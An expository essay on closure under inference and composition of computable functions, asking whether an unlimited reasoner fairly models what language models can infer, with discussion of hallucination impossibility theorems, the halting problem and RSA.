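# Bounded reasoning and the unlimited-computation idealisation: is closure under composition a fair model of what language models can infer?

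## Reasoning steps, composition and closure

The unlimited-computation idealisation assumes that a reasoner who can take each of several steps on its own can also chain them in any order and for any length of time. Such a reasoner reaches everything that its starting knowledge and its steps allow, which mathematicians call the closure of the knowledge under the steps. Real reasoners, both people and machines, fall well short of this closure because they run out of time or memory, or never try the chain that would have worked. Theorists of bounded reasoning study what a reasoner can still infer under such limits. People often argue from what a language model can do in one step to what it can infer altogether, but that argument is valid only for a reasoner that chains its steps freely.

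### A small example

A reasoning step is one operation that takes some premises or data and returns a conclusion or new data. Take the step that logicians call modus ponens: from P and "if P then Q", conclude Q. Let P stand for "it is raining", Q for "the street is wet" and R for "the street is slippery", and write P→Q for "if P then Q". A reasoner whose only step is modus ponens begins with

P, P→Q, Q→R

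and works in rounds. In each round it applies the step to everything that it held when the round began, and adds the results. Round one yields Q, from P and P→Q. It cannot yet yield R, since R needs Q and Q has only just arrived. Round two yields R, from Q and Q→R. Round three adds nothing.

The five statements the reasoner now holds form a fixed point, meaning that the allowed steps add nothing new to them. They are also the closure of the three starting statements, which is everything reachable from those three by applying the allowed steps any finite number of times. Several fields have their own name for computing a closure. Krötzsch (2018), in *Database Theory*, lists forward chaining, materialisation and saturation alongside deductive closure.

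The closure of what a reasoner knows depends on which inference steps it can use, so a description of the closure has to specify them. "If it is raining, the street is slippery" (P→R) follows from the premises by any ordinary standard, but modus ponens alone never produces it. If the reasoner can also join two conditionals end to end, it infers P→R in the first round, and the closure contains six statements. If it can use all the steps of ordinary logic, the closure is infinite, because from P it can infer "P or S" for any statement S.

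### The general definition

Taşkesen (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Understanding*, states the construction in a form that does not depend on logic. A learner there has some concepts from the start, plus a set of rules, each of which unlocks one concept for a learner who already has certain others (finitely many of them). For a set K of concepts, let Φ(K) be K together with every concept that some rule unlocks from K. One application of Φ is one round. A fixed point is a set with Φ(K) = K, and the closure of K, cl(K), is the smallest fixed point that contains K. Taşkesen proves that the rounds lead exactly there:

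cl(K) = K ∪ Φ(K) ∪ Φ(Φ(K)) ∪ …

The idea of the proof is short. Call the union on the right U. If all the prerequisites of a rule lie in U, then, since there are only finitely many, they have all turned up by some round n. The rule then delivers its conclusion by round n+1, which is still inside U. So U is a fixed point. And any fixed point that contains K must contain Φ(K), hence Φ(Φ(K)), and so on through every round, so no fixed point that contains K can be smaller than U. (The definition needs the word "smallest" because the set of all concepts whatever is a fixed point too: nothing remains to add to it.)

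In Taşkesen's example, two learners both begin with counting. One gets addition from counting, then spatial arrays from addition, then multiplication from addition and arrays together. The other gets arrays first and addition from arrays, then reaches multiplication by the same last rule. They reach the same closure by different routes. The theorems don't require concepts to be true, and Taşkesen allows a concept to be a widespread misconception. A step is sound if it never leads from true premises to a false conclusion. A reasoner with unsound steps also has a closure, but it contains false statements.

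The closure does not record how much computation it takes to derive a statement. Q and R are both members, although R took longer to reach. *Semantic Channel Theory* (Xu, 2026) records this difference as derivation depth, the number of the round in which a statement first appears. Q has depth one and R has depth two. (Depth counts rounds, so a conclusion that rests on two separately derived premises also has depth two, though it takes three steps in all.) But when Xu turns to communication, a sender need transmit only the statements that the receiver could not derive from the rest. In the example, these are P, P→Q and Q→R. The receiver then has to derive Q and R, but the computation this takes is not counted.

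### The laws of a closure operator

Alfred Tarski, the Polish logician, studied in the 1920s and 1930s what all operations of this sort have in common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algebraic Propositional Logic* (2016) gives his starting point. A deduction from a set X is a finite sequence of formulas, each of which is a member of X, or an axiom, or the result of applying a rule to earlier formulas in the sequence. Write C(X) for everything that one can deduce from X. Then:

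- X ⊆ C(X). The closure contains the start.
- If X ⊆ Y, then C(X) ⊆ C(Y). The closure grows with the start, or at least never shrinks.
- C(C(X)) = C(X). Taking the closure a second time adds nothing.

Mathematicians call any operation that obeys these laws a closure operator, whether or not it has to do with logic.

Under the law about growth, a new premise never removes an earlier conclusion. Reasoning with this property is called monotone, and closure under fixed steps is monotone by construction. Suppose that the reasoner in the example looks out of the window, sees a dry street, and adds "not Q" to its premises. Its closure now contains both Q and "not Q", because modus ponens only adds statements. A person in that position would give up a belief, perhaps that the weather report was right. Taşkesen writes that any reasonable notion of consequence must obey all three laws. That is right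 for consequence in Tarski's sense, but learners in the model obey the laws only because it sets aside inconsistency and the revision of beliefs, as Taşkesen notes.

Tarski also required that anything that follows from X follow from some finite part of X. Since deductions are also finite in length, an unlimited reasoner can reach any one conclusion in the closure in a finite number of steps, but it must have no fixed limit on that number. For example, a reasoner might start with "1 is a number" and have a step that leads from "n is a number" to "n+1 is a number". It reaches the statement about one million in round 999,999, and it reaches every other number in some round, but the rounds never end. Taşkesen shows that when the set of possible conclusions is finite, the rounds do end, and there are at most as many of them as there are concepts.

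### Functions and composition

Some steps transform data instead of deriving statements, and it is natural to treat these as functions. Composition means feeding the output of one step into another. Mathematicians write "f, then g" as g∘f, which reads from right to left. If f adds one and g squares, then g∘f turns 3 into 16, while f∘g turns 3 into 10. The derivation of R above was also a composition, since the second use of modus ponens took the output of the first as an input.

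A function is computable if some program produces its value in finitely many operations. This is a very weak requirement, because a function still counts as computable even if its values take longer than the age of the universe to work out.

Logicians have a standard way to define computable functions exactly, and it uses closure. *Recursive functions* (Mukund, 2004) defines the recursive functions as the smallest set that contains certain initial functions, such as adding one, and is closed under composition and two further operations. One of these, minimalization, searches upwards for the first number that passes a test. The search may never end, so some functions have no value for some inputs. The construction parallels the example with P, Q and R, with functions in place of statements. Under this definition, computable functions compose automatically. If they are defined in terms of programs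 instead, one has to show that they compose, roughly by running one program and passing its output to the next.

### Three claims that share a name

The word "closed" now does three jobs, and it is easy to slide from one to another without noticing.

- A class of functions is closed under composition if g∘f belongs to the class whenever f and g do. The computable functions are closed in this sense. The functions that add at most ten are not: adding seven twice adds fourteen.
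- A set of statements is closed under consequence if it already contains everything that follows from it, so that C(X) = X. The three premises of the example are not closed under modus ponens, and the five statements at the end are.
- An agent is closed under its steps if it in fact draws every conclusion that they allow.

The claims about functions and statements are mathematical, so a proof can settle them once the class or the rules are fixed. The claim about an agent is empirical, and theorems about C(X) bear on it only if there is some reason to think that the agent carries out the rounds.

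There are good reasons to doubt that closure is a fair model of human reasoning. *Logic and Reasoning* (Harman, 1984) argues that logic concerns what implies what, while reasoning is a procedure for changing one's beliefs, which can remove beliefs as well as add them. Modus ponens is not a rule about belief. Someone who believes P and P→Q, and sees that Q is absurd, should probably drop one of the premises. Even where Q is harmless, there may be no point in adding it. "The mind is finite", Harman writes, and filling it with as many consequences as possible would be a terrible waste of time. On his view, drawing every available conclusion would be both impossible and irrational.

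Counting conclusions that the agent holds only implicitly does not save the claim, because these fall far short of the closure. Harman thinks people implicitly believe that 10,001 + 1 = 10,002, though hardly anyone has ever had the thought, but he extends this only to what one's explicit beliefs obviously imply. The rules of arithmetic also determine whether any given 500-digit number is prime, yet nobody believes the answer, even implicitly, before working it out.

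A person may fail to draw even an obvious conclusion. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Closure Principles* describes a woman who knows that she has ten fingers. She also knows that their number can't be prime if there are ten of them, but she never takes the single step of putting the two together.

Philosophers who debate "epistemic closure" are mostly concerned with a different question, whether a conclusion counts as knowledge once somebody has drawn it. Alspector-Kelly's *Epistemic Closure* reviews the versions of the principle. The simplest, which appears mainly in formal logics of knowledge, is that anyone who knows P knows whatever P implies. A more careful version requires that the person also know that P implies Q, but such a person might still not believe Q. The popular recent versions therefore include the inference in the condition: if you know P and come to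 believe Q by competently deducing it from P, while still knowing P throughout, then you know Q. Even this has opponents. In Fred Dretske's example, a visitor to the zoo knows that the animal in the pen is a zebra and infers that it is not a cleverly disguised mule, but in Dretske's view does not know that it isn't. Because the recent form of the principle applies only to people who have drawn the conclusion, it no longer implies that anybody draws one.

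Taşkesen uses one symbol for the concepts a learner has acquired so far, a set that is "not assumed to be closed under inference", and another for the closure of that set, which contains what the learner could reach in principle. Models in logic that treat the two sets as the same describe agents who know every consequence of what they know, a problem called logical omniscience.

### What a language model does with a step

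A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. A forward pass is one run of the network from its input to a prediction of the next token. The surrounding program picks a token based on that prediction, adds it to the text, and runs the network again on the result. The context window is the maximum number of tokens the network can take in at once, including the model's own output. Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which is called written-out reasoning or chain of thought. A model that has written "so the street is wet" can read those words in every later pass, and needs only one more application of modus ponens to reach "slippery". A model that must answer at once has to combine both steps inside the network without writing down the intermediate conclusion, which researchers call latent reasoning. Two budgets,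 or limits on computation, apply here. The work the network can do in one pass limits each step, and the context window limits the length of the chain.

### What "the model can infer X" might mean

Suppose a model's training text contains P, P→Q and Q→R, but not R itself. Whether the model "can infer" R depends on what counts as a demonstration.

On the weakest reading, some prompt and some budget would yield R. This reading is the closest to the mathematics, but it is easy to satisfy. The prompt might lay out the premises side by side and spell out the first step or, unless the rules exclude it, contain R and ask the model to repeat it. A claim of this kind means little unless we know how much of the inference the prompt supplied.

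On a stronger reading, a reasonable prompt yields R reliably. For example, when someone asks in ordinary words and without hints whether the street is slippery, the model answers correctly nearly every time, however the question is phrased. Both "reasonable" and "reliably" need a figure or a rule, but there is no natural place to draw the line. Harman met the same problem with people, and in *Change in view* (2008) he treats implicit belief as a matter of degree, which depends on how easily and automatically a person can infer something from their explicit beliefs.

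A model might pass every direct test on R and still not infer R unprompted, much like the woman with ten fingers, who would surely answer correctly if asked. A model that does infer R unprompted might, for example, warn a user who asks for the quickest way to cycle home that the street will be slippery.

The difference matters in practice when, for example, a developer deletes Q from the training text but leaves in P and P→Q. The closure is unchanged, so if the trained model behaves like the unlimited reasoner, the deletion was pointless. If the model would produce Q only for someone who already knew which premises to include in the prompt, the deletion may have achieved most of what the developer wanted. A proof that computable functions compose doesn't settle which case holds, because it concerns what some program could do with unlimited computation. If a language model can take each of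 several steps individually, how much of their closure does it infer, with how much computation, and in which of these senses of "infer"?

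## The reasoner with unlimited computation as a theoretical limit

Theorists assume unlimited computation because results that account for a limited computation budget are hard to state and go out of date quickly. They rarely think any real system has unlimited computation. A theorem about what a network can infer in one forward pass has to specify details such as the number of layers and the precision of the arithmetic, and it may not hold for later designs. A theorem about closure depends only on the starting knowledge and the allowed steps. It also covers all weaker reasoners, since a reasoner that takes only some of those steps reaches only part of the closure.

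### What carries over to weaker reasoners

Let X be a reasoner's starting knowledge, cl(X) the closure of X under a given set of inference steps, and L the set of conclusions that a reasoner with a limited budget reaches from X using the same steps. Then L is a subset of cl(X), whatever the budget and whatever machine the limited reasoner runs on. It therefore cannot reach any statement outside cl(X), though it may also fail to reach some statements inside it.

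The premises about the rain and the slippery street are P, P→Q and Q→R. "The trams are late" is not in their closure under modus ponens, so a reasoner that has only these premises and that rule will never derive it, however fast it is. R is in the closure, but a reasoner that stops after one round of inference does not reach it.

The gap between a bounded reasoner and an unlimited one is sometimes provably enormous. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) lists several such problems, including Presburger arithmetic, the theory of the natural numbers with addition and order but no multiplication. A program can settle every statement in this theory, so an unlimited reasoner knows all the answers. But for statements of length n, the time required in the worst case is at least 2^(2^(cn)) for some positive constant c. Doubling the length of the statement squares the exponent,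 so a physical reasoner can work out only a small part of the theory's closure.

The unlimited reasoner is still useful to a developer who wants to keep Q from a model. If the developer deletes both Q and P→Q from the training text, even an unlimited reasoner can't use modus ponens to derive Q from the remaining text, so no limited reasoner can either. This guarantee needs no experiments. Deleting only Q leaves the closure unchanged, because Q still follows from P and P→Q. The developer then has no guarantee, but a limited model may still fail to infer Q.

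The guarantee covers only reasoners with no other knowledge and no other steps. A model might, for example, guess that the street is wet because streets in its training text usually are. Nobody has a complete list of the steps a real language model can take, so a careful theorist will choose a generous list. But a more generous list leaves fewer statements outside the closure. If every computable function counts as a step, then so does the program that ignores its input and prints Q, and the bound excludes nothing.

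### An unlimited reasoner inside a theory of hallucination

A language model hallucinates when it produces a false or unsupported statement. One theory of hallucination treats each answer as the result of an auction in which components of the network, holding different parts of its knowledge, compete to shape the response. Describing what the components could contribute requires an account of reasoning, and the theory uses a reasoner with unlimited computation as its reference point.

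In this account, every transformation of knowledge takes some amount of computation, measured, for example, by the number of inference rules it applies or the length of a written-out chain of thought. F_C is the set of transformations that take at most C. These amounts add under composition, so if f is in F_C and g is in F_D, then g∘f is in F_(C+D). F_∞ contains every transformation that takes a finite amount of computation, so each of them ends, but no fixed limit covers them all.

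A question supplies a context Q, and only some conclusions are relevant to Q within the budget. Write R_C(Q) for these. One round of reasoning applies what the theory terms the emergence operator:

E_C(A|Q) = A ∪ (everything in R_C(Q) that some f in F_C produces from A)

The reasoner keeps what it has, applies every transformation it has enough computation for, and adds the relevant results to the set. Because it never removes anything, its reasoning is monotone.

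The fixed-point theorem is then much the same as for Taşkesen's learner: the union of all the rounds is the smallest fixed point of E_C that contains A. We write cl_C(A) for this set, omitting Q from the notation, and cl_∞(A) for its counterpart with F_∞. The theorem also holds when the set of possible knowledge is infinite.

### Does unlimited reasoning create information?

The theory measures the information in a body of knowledge by a number μ_C(A|Q), which may depend on the budget C and the context. Its Theorem 5 concerns the unlimited case:

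μ_∞(cl_∞(A)|Q) = μ_∞(A|Q)

Reasoning with unlimited computation preserves information. A mathematician who derives the consequences of some axioms makes information accessible, but the axioms already contained all of it. Any apparent gain in information when a real system reasons is therefore an effect of its limited computation.

This theorem is less substantial than it sounds. Its proof is two lines long, and most of the result is contained in the assumption that μ_∞ gives the same value to any two sets with the same closure. A and cl_∞(A) have the same closure by Tarski's third law, so μ_∞ gives them the same value.

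A different measure shows how much depends on the assumption. Suppose we count the relevant statements a reasoner holds, and that everything in the rain example is relevant. The premises P, P→Q and Q→R score three, and their closure, which adds Q and R, scores five. On a finite set of statements, counting meets the other requirements that the theory originally placed on a measure, such as giving zero for the empty set and never falling as knowledge grows. Yet under this measure, deduction increases information even without a computation budget.

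There is a reasonable case for the assumption all the same. If "the information in A" is to mean "what one could in principle get out of A", then two sets with the same closure ought to score the same, and the theorem spells out that choice of meaning. The theory illustrates it with a matrix M and its diagonal form D = V⁻¹MV, where V holds the eigenvectors of M. D displays properties of the matrix that were hard to see before, although they were there all along. (Strictly, D and V together carry the information in M. D alone does not, since different matrices can share the same eigenvalues.)

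The contrast with limited reasoning is less secure. In the theory's numerical illustration, a reasoner with a finite budget goes from three bits to five in one round, while one with an infinite budget sees all five from the start. But the theory's concrete measure, which assigns a size to the relevant part of cl_C(A), shows no gain from reasoning at any budget, so preservation under this measure does not require unlimited computation. Because cl_C(A) is a fixed point of E_C, its closure at budget C is itself, and the measure gives A and cl_C(A) the same value whether C is 1 or ∞.

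The current version of the theory makes weaker claims than the October 2025 version. The earlier version assumed a finite stock of knowledge and an axiom that any two steps of the unlimited reasoner compile into one, so a single application of E_∞ gave the closure. The current version obtains the closure by applying E_∞ repeatedly. It also drops the claim that the information in independent bodies of knowledge adds up, because a sum would count twice any conclusion that both lead to. The main theorem, on hallucination, is that no auction can combine truthful components, contributions that balance to zero, a reason for every relevant component to take part, and the best available answer. It used to apply to any question that brings in two or more relevant facts, but now applies where the components contest a relevant fact. In the simplest case, this means a fact that all of them hold. The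 theorem may not apply to three components that overlap in pairs but have no fact common to all three.

### A budget for each step and a budget for the chain

The budget C in cl_C(A) limits what the reasoner can do in one round but not the number of rounds, which is why so little depended on C above.

If we ignore the relevance filter and assume that the reasoner builds every transformation from basic rules that each take one unit of computation, then cl_1(A) = cl_∞(A), so a budget of one unit per round doesn't restrict what the reasoner can eventually infer. It can carry out any long transformation by applying one rule per round and keeping each intermediate result for the next. This takes more rounds than the unlimited reasoner needs, but the number of rounds is not limited. A basic rule that needed more computation than the budget would never become available, however many rounds the reasoner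 had.

If the chain were instead limited to m rounds, each with budget C, the reasoner could apply at most mC basic rules in sequence.

The relevance filter has an odd effect. Suppose that basic rules of cost 1 lead from S0 to S1, from S1 to S2, and so on up to Sn. The reasoner starts with S0, and the context contains only Sn. In the theory's original definition, a statement is relevant if the reasoner can get from it to something in the context, or from the context to it, at a cost of at most C. So only the last few statements in the chain, from S(n−C) to Sn, are relevant.

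In the first round the reasoner has enough computation to go from S0 as far as S(C). It keeps a result only if that result is also relevant, so it needs some Si with n−C ≤ i ≤ C, which exists exactly when n ≤ 2C. In that case the reasoner keeps S(C) or something closer to the end, and a second round takes it to Sn. If n is greater than 2C, the filter discards everything the first round produced. The reasoner still has only S0, so the second round repeats the first, and the fixed point is {S0}.

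With C = 2 and n = 4, the relevant statements are S2, S3 and S4. The reasoner derives S1 and S2 in round one, keeps S2, and reaches S4 in round two. With the same C and one more link in the chain (n = 5), the first relevant statement is S3, so the reasoner discards both S1 and S2 and never makes progress.

The exact threshold depends on how "relevant" is defined and on what the context contains. The current version includes a worked example in which a statement counts as relevant only if it follows from the context. On that reading, Sn is the only relevant statement, and the reasoner reaches it only if n ≤ C. The original definition gives n ≤ 3C if the context contains both S0 and Sn, as it might when someone asks whether one follows from the other. In each case, the filter limits the length of the chain that the reasoner can complete, and this limit does not represent tiredness or lack of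 time.

A real reasoner also could not apply this filter. The theory builds the context from the correct answer and what the question mentions, so deciding which intermediate results to keep requires knowing the answer in advance. A person trying to prove something has to keep lemmas without knowing whether they will help.

### Errors that no computable model avoids

Assuming an unlimited reasoner is easier to justify in proofs that something is impossible. The best-known example is Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine correctly, in every case, whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) applies this result to language models. Any model that runs on a computer and answers every such question with yes or no must get infinitely many of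 them wrong. If it got only finitely many wrong, a program could look up the correct answers to those in a table and use the model for the rest, which would solve the halting problem.

The argument doesn't depend on the network, its training or the speed of the computer. It holds for a model given a trillion years to answer each question, so it also holds for any model given less time.

"Unlimited computation" can mean either having no fixed limit on running time or already holding the whole of an infinite closure. A reasoner of the first kind is an ordinary program, but one of the second kind may be something more. Suppose a reasoner's step is to simulate a program for one more instruction and write down "it stops" if the program does. The closure then contains that statement for exactly the programs that stop, so anyone who could inspect the whole closure could answer every halting question,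 which no program can do. Both kinds of reasoner are upper bounds on every real system, but the second is a looser bound, and impossibility proofs about programs do not apply to it.

Xu and colleagues prove a different kind of limit, in which the correct answers are computable. In their formal setting, a language model is a computable function from strings to strings, and training moves it through a series of states. A function f gives the one correct output for each input, and the model learns from examples of f. The model hallucinates with respect to f if, in every state, it gets at least one input wrong.

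The proof uses diagonalisation, Georg Cantor's method for showing that some infinite sets are larger than others. Suppose that a program can list all the models of some class, and hence all their states, as h0, h1, h2, and so on. List all possible inputs as s0, s1, s2, and so on. Choose f so that its value on s0 differs from the output of h0, its value on s1 differs from the output of h1, and in general f(si) ≠ hi(si). Each state hi is then wrong about the input si. The function f is computable because a program can find f(si) by running hi on si and returning something else.

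The result is stronger if f(si) differs from the outputs of all the states from h0 to hi. Then h5 is wrong about s5, s6 and every later input. Xu and colleagues claim only infinitely many errors in their theorem, but this construction makes each state wrong on all but finitely many inputs.

A program can list a class containing all models that answer within a time polynomial in the length of the input, so there is one computable function f on which they all make mistakes. For computable models in general, Xu and colleagues prove only that each model makes mistakes on some computable f. No single computable f could make all computable models err, because a program that computes f is itself a computable model and makes no mistakes on f. The theorem therefore rules out a single training procedure that produces a perfect model whatever computable f the examples come from, but it does not identify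 a computable question that is beyond all models.

Xu and colleagues conclude that nobody can eliminate hallucination from real language models. Their proof does support this for a model that must answer every conceivable question, but f is a peculiar function. Its only definition is that it disagrees with the models on the list, and nothing suggests that people want to know its values. The result also does not account for a model's mistakes on problems well within its computational power, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge. A model that always replies "I don't know" escapes the proof entirely. So does one that can look up facts about f in a database, because it no longer depends on examples alone. (A pocket calculator would not help in the same way. A model with a fixed calculator is just another computable function.)

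### Infinitely many errors can be rare

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the mathematics but dispute its importance. An infinite set of inputs can have a tiny probability. Suppose a user asks question number i with probability (1/2)^(i+1), for i = 0, 1, 2 and so on. A model that is wrong about every question from number 20 onwards makes infinitely many errors, but the user will see one only about once in a million questions.

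Mohsin and colleagues infer from a theorem about infinitely many errors that hallucination is "pervasive rather than exceptional". That does not follow.

Suzuki and colleagues also prove a positive theorem. For any probability distribution over inputs and any rule about which outputs are acceptable, even a rule that no program can compute, there is a training procedure that brings the probability of an error as close to zero as one likes, with a probability as close to one as one likes. The procedure needs enough training examples drawn from that distribution, each with an acceptable output. This theorem is compatible with the negative result, which they strengthen by exhibiting a single rule about acceptable outputs on which every computable model errs infinitely often. No program can follow this rule, for the reason given above.

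The proof uses a simple training procedure that stores the training examples in a dictionary. If a question is in the dictionary, the model repeats the stored answer, and otherwise it returns an empty string. Long questions are rare under any fixed distribution, and with enough data, nearly all the short questions that people ask will have appeared in the training examples.

The amount of data needed is very large because it grows exponentially with the length of the questions to be covered. With 27 characters (the letters and a space), there are about 4 × 10^28 strings of length 20, and most real questions are longer than that. Suzuki and colleagues prove that their bound is close to the best possible unless one assumes something about the structure of language. They use the dictionary to argue that if hallucination is a problem in practice, the cause is the data or the algorithm, and a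 diagonal argument cannot explain it. They don't propose the dictionary as a practical method.

The reply seems right on that point, but two risks remain. The theorem requires users' questions to come from the same distribution as the training examples, which they may not, and an attacker can look for exactly the questions that almost nobody asks. A low error rate also doesn't show that a system can infer, since the dictionary may answer nearly every question correctly without inferring anything. If it stores P and P→Q, it cannot produce Q unless somebody has stored Q too.

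*Paradigms for computation*, an essay on how people have thought about programs, is more sceptical about limits of this sort. It discusses the argument, made by Roger Penrose among others, that Gödel's incompleteness theorem prevents computers from doing mathematics as people do. The theorem is correct, but the essay argues that the conclusion was mistaken, because logicians studied programs that must always be right and paid little attention to programs that learn from large, messy inputs and sometimes fail. An upper bound on reasoners that never err does not apply to one that is usually right. The essay also points out that for questions up to any fixed length, some finite table contains all the correct answers to the halting problem. Nobody can say in general how to find that table, but its existence shows that the halting problem is unsolvable only when the questions can be of any length.

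These objections limit what one can conclude from the bound, but they do not refute it. The proof shows that no language model can answer every halting question correctly, which leaves open whether a model can answer most of the halting questions that programmers ask.

### A public key and its private key

The opposite inference, from what an unlimited reasoner can do to what a real one can do, fails most clearly in cryptography. In the RSA system, which Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman published in the 1970s, a person picks two large primes p and q and publishes their product N and a number e. Anyone can encrypt a message m by computing the remainder when m^e is divided by N. Decrypting it requires a private number d for which e × d leaves remainder 1 when divided by (p−1)(q−1).

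Let p = 5, q = 11 and e = 3, so that N = 55 and (p−1)(q−1) = 40. Then d = 27 works, because 3 × 27 = 81, which leaves remainder 1 on division by 40. The message 2 is encrypted as 2³ = 8, and decrypting it gives 2 again, because 8^27 leaves remainder 2 on division by 55. Someone who sees only 55 and 3 can recover d with simple arithmetic, by trying to divide 55 by 2, 3, 4 and 5 until they find the factors, and then searching for d.

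The same steps lead from any RSA public key to its private key. An unlimited reasoner that knows N and e therefore "knows" d, as any logically omniscient agent would. The public key alone has the same closure as the two keys together, so by the preservation theorem they carry the same information.

In practice N commonly has 617 digits, and its smaller prime factor may have over 300. A computer that tested a billion billion divisors per second could need more than 10^280 years to find it. Other methods are much faster than trial division, but no published method can factor a number this size on an ordinary computer. A large enough quantum computer could, and nobody has proved that an ordinary computer never will. Measures of usable information, which count only what a reasoner can extract with limited computation, can distinguish the two keys, unlike a measure that depends only on the closure.

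Some secrets are safe even from a reasoner with unlimited computation. In a one-time pad, the sender shifts each letter of the message by its own random amount and uses those amounts only once. An intercepted K could have come from any letter with equal probability, and no computation changes that. The negative use of the idealisation therefore gives a guarantee here that RSA lacks. An unlimited reasoner can compute p, q and d from N and e, so a developer who deletes p, q and d from a training text but leaves N and e has not changed the closure. In practice, the developer has still kept the secret about as well as anyone knows how to.

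## The composition argument for computable functions

Karpowicz's auction theory of hallucination, the source of the operator E_C, starts from an assumption about what a reasoner's knowledge includes. As Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, puts it, knowledge is closed under the transformations that computable functions make available. An argument for such an assumption might run like this:

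1. Each reasoning step is a computable function.
2. If f and g are computable functions, then so is g∘f.
3. A reasoner that can do f and can do g can do g∘f.
4. Nothing limits the number of steps.

Therefore, the reasoner can infer the whole closure of what it knows.

The conclusion follows from (3) and (4) alone. If the reasoner can do every chain of n allowed steps, then by (3) it can also do every chain of n+1, since that is a chain of n followed by one more step. By (4), n can be as large as we like. The mathematical premise, (2), supports (3) by ruling out one way it could be false. If composing two computable functions could produce an uncomputable one, there would be chains that no machine could do, and (3) would be false for every reasoner that is a machine.

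Premise (1) raises few problems. Composition also covers steps that need several inputs, as modus ponens does. For example, if one function returns 3 and another returns x+1, multiplying their outputs gives the composite function 3(x+1). A language model's forward pass is a finite amount of arithmetic, so a program can compute it. When the surrounding program picks the next token at random, the same text can lead to different outputs, but the step is still a function if we count the random numbers among its inputs.

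### Running one program on the output of another

To prove (2), let F be a program that computes f and G a program that computes g. Let H be the program that runs F on an input x, then runs G on F's output and returns the result. H returns g(f(x)), so g∘f is computable. If F takes s operations and G takes t, then H takes s + t, plus a few to pass F's output to G. The construction is the same for every pair of programs.

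In the standard theory, all functions take and return natural numbers. The proof relies on this, because it means G can take whatever F returns as its input. If F returned a drawing and G expected a list of digits, H would need another program to convert the drawing into digits.

F might also never stop. Suppose F takes a number x and searches for the first even number greater than both x and 2 that is not the sum of two primes. Nobody has found such a number or proved that none exists, so nobody knows whether F stops. Computability theorists allow for this by working with partial functions, which may have no value for some inputs. The composite g∘f has a value at x exactly when F stops on x and G then stops on f(x). This holds even if G ignores its input and always returns 0, because H still runs F first and might never finish.

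With this convention, (2) is true for partial functions. It is also true for functions whose programs always stop, because if F and G both stop on every input, so does H.

A step that never ends is a more serious problem for a reasoner that works in rounds, because the next round can't begin until every step has finished. The reasoner can avoid getting stuck by interleaving the steps. It carries out one operation of each in turn, then another of each, and starts new steps as new results arrive. Every step that would finish on its own still finishes, though the endless ones slow it down.

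### What composition does not provide

Textbooks build up the computable functions from simple ones. Earlham College's *Recursive Function Theory* compares this to working in an axiomatic system, with the initial functions as axioms and the methods for building new functions as rules of inference. The usual initial functions are the constant 0, the successor function, which adds one, and the projections, each of which returns one of its inputs.

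Composition alone yields only constants and functions of the form x + c from the initial functions, where x is one of the inputs and c is a fixed number. The initial functions themselves all have one of these forms, since a projection is x + 0. When we compose functions of these forms, the outer one either returns its own constant or adds a constant to one of the inner functions' results, so the new function also has one of these forms. Therefore, no number of compositions will produce x + y, or even 2x.

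A reasoner that holds the number 3 and can add one will reach 7, the answer to "what is 3 + 4?", in four steps. If it continues, it will also reach 8, 9 and every larger number, so the closure of 3 under "add one" contains the right answer and infinitely many wrong ones. To answer the question, the reasoner must use the second number, 4, to decide when to stop, but composition does not let an input set the number of steps. Showing that an answer belongs to a reasoner's closure therefore does not show that the reasoner can identify it as the answer.

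Primitive recursion lets an input control the length of the chain. For addition, it uses two equations:

x + 0 = x
x + (y+1) = (x + y) + 1

The second input now determines how many times to add one. Repeating addition gives multiplication, and repeating multiplication gives powers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions* (2020), almost all the functions on natural numbers that ordinary mathematics uses can be built this way. Functions built this way have a value for every input, because the number of repetitions is fixed before each loop begins.

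The primitive recursive functions still leave out some computable functions. A program can list all the primitive recursive functions of one input as g0, g1, g2 and so on, and compute the function whose value at x is g_x(x) + 1. By the same diagonal argument as in the proof about hallucination, this function differs from every function on the list, so it isn't primitive recursive.

The remaining computable functions require unbounded search (minimalization), which may never end. Stephen Kleene proved in 1936 that a single search is enough for any computable function. When a program stops, the record of its run is finite, so we can encode it as a number. Primitive recursion is enough to check whether a given number encodes a complete and correct record of program e running on input x. We therefore search for the smallest number that passes this check and read the output from the end of the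 record.

Since e can itself be an input, Kleene's construction provides a universal function, U(e, x), which gives the output of program e on input x. U must be undefined for some inputs. Otherwise, U(x, x) + 1 would be a computable function defined everywhere, and some program j would compute it. But at input j, its value would be both U(j, j) and U(j, j) + 1. A computationally universal system must therefore be able to run programs that never stop.

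If we add U to the initial functions, composition alone is enough. We obtain the function that program 12 computes by giving U the constant 12 and the input x, and the same works for every other program. We therefore learn very little from the claim that a model's abilities are closed under composition until we know which abilities it starts with. The closure is tiny if those abilities are "add one" and "return the first input", but it contains every computable function if they include simulating any program.

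### The cost of a chain

In the proof of (2), H ran in time s + t, plus a little for the handover. This total can be large relative to the length of x, because t is the time G takes on f(x), and f(x) may be much longer than x.

Squaring repeatedly from 2 gives 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on, and each squaring roughly doubles the number of binary digits. After thirty squarings the result is 2^(2^30), which takes about 1.07 billion bits, or 134 megabytes, to write down. After 300, it would take more bits than there are atoms in the observable universe. A reasoner that can square any number and has unlimited computation could write out that result, but a real computer could not, even though it can square numbers.

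Sometimes we can avoid the long intermediate result. Someone who needs only the last decimal digit can discard the others after each squaring. The square of a number that ends in 6 also ends in 6, so the answer is 6 after the second squaring and every later one. The program H in the proof doesn't use such shortcuts, and many functions may not have any.

Computer scientists often treat a function as practical to compute if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that the time it takes is at most some fixed power of the length of the input. Suppose F takes at most n^a operations on an input of length n, and G takes at most n^b. F can write at most one symbol per operation, so its output has at most n^a symbols. G then takes at most (n^a)^b = n^(ab) operations on that output, and the total is at most n^a + n^(ab), which is still polynomial. The same reasoning applies to any fixed number of functions.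 Polynomial-time functions are therefore closed under composition, although the power can grow quickly.

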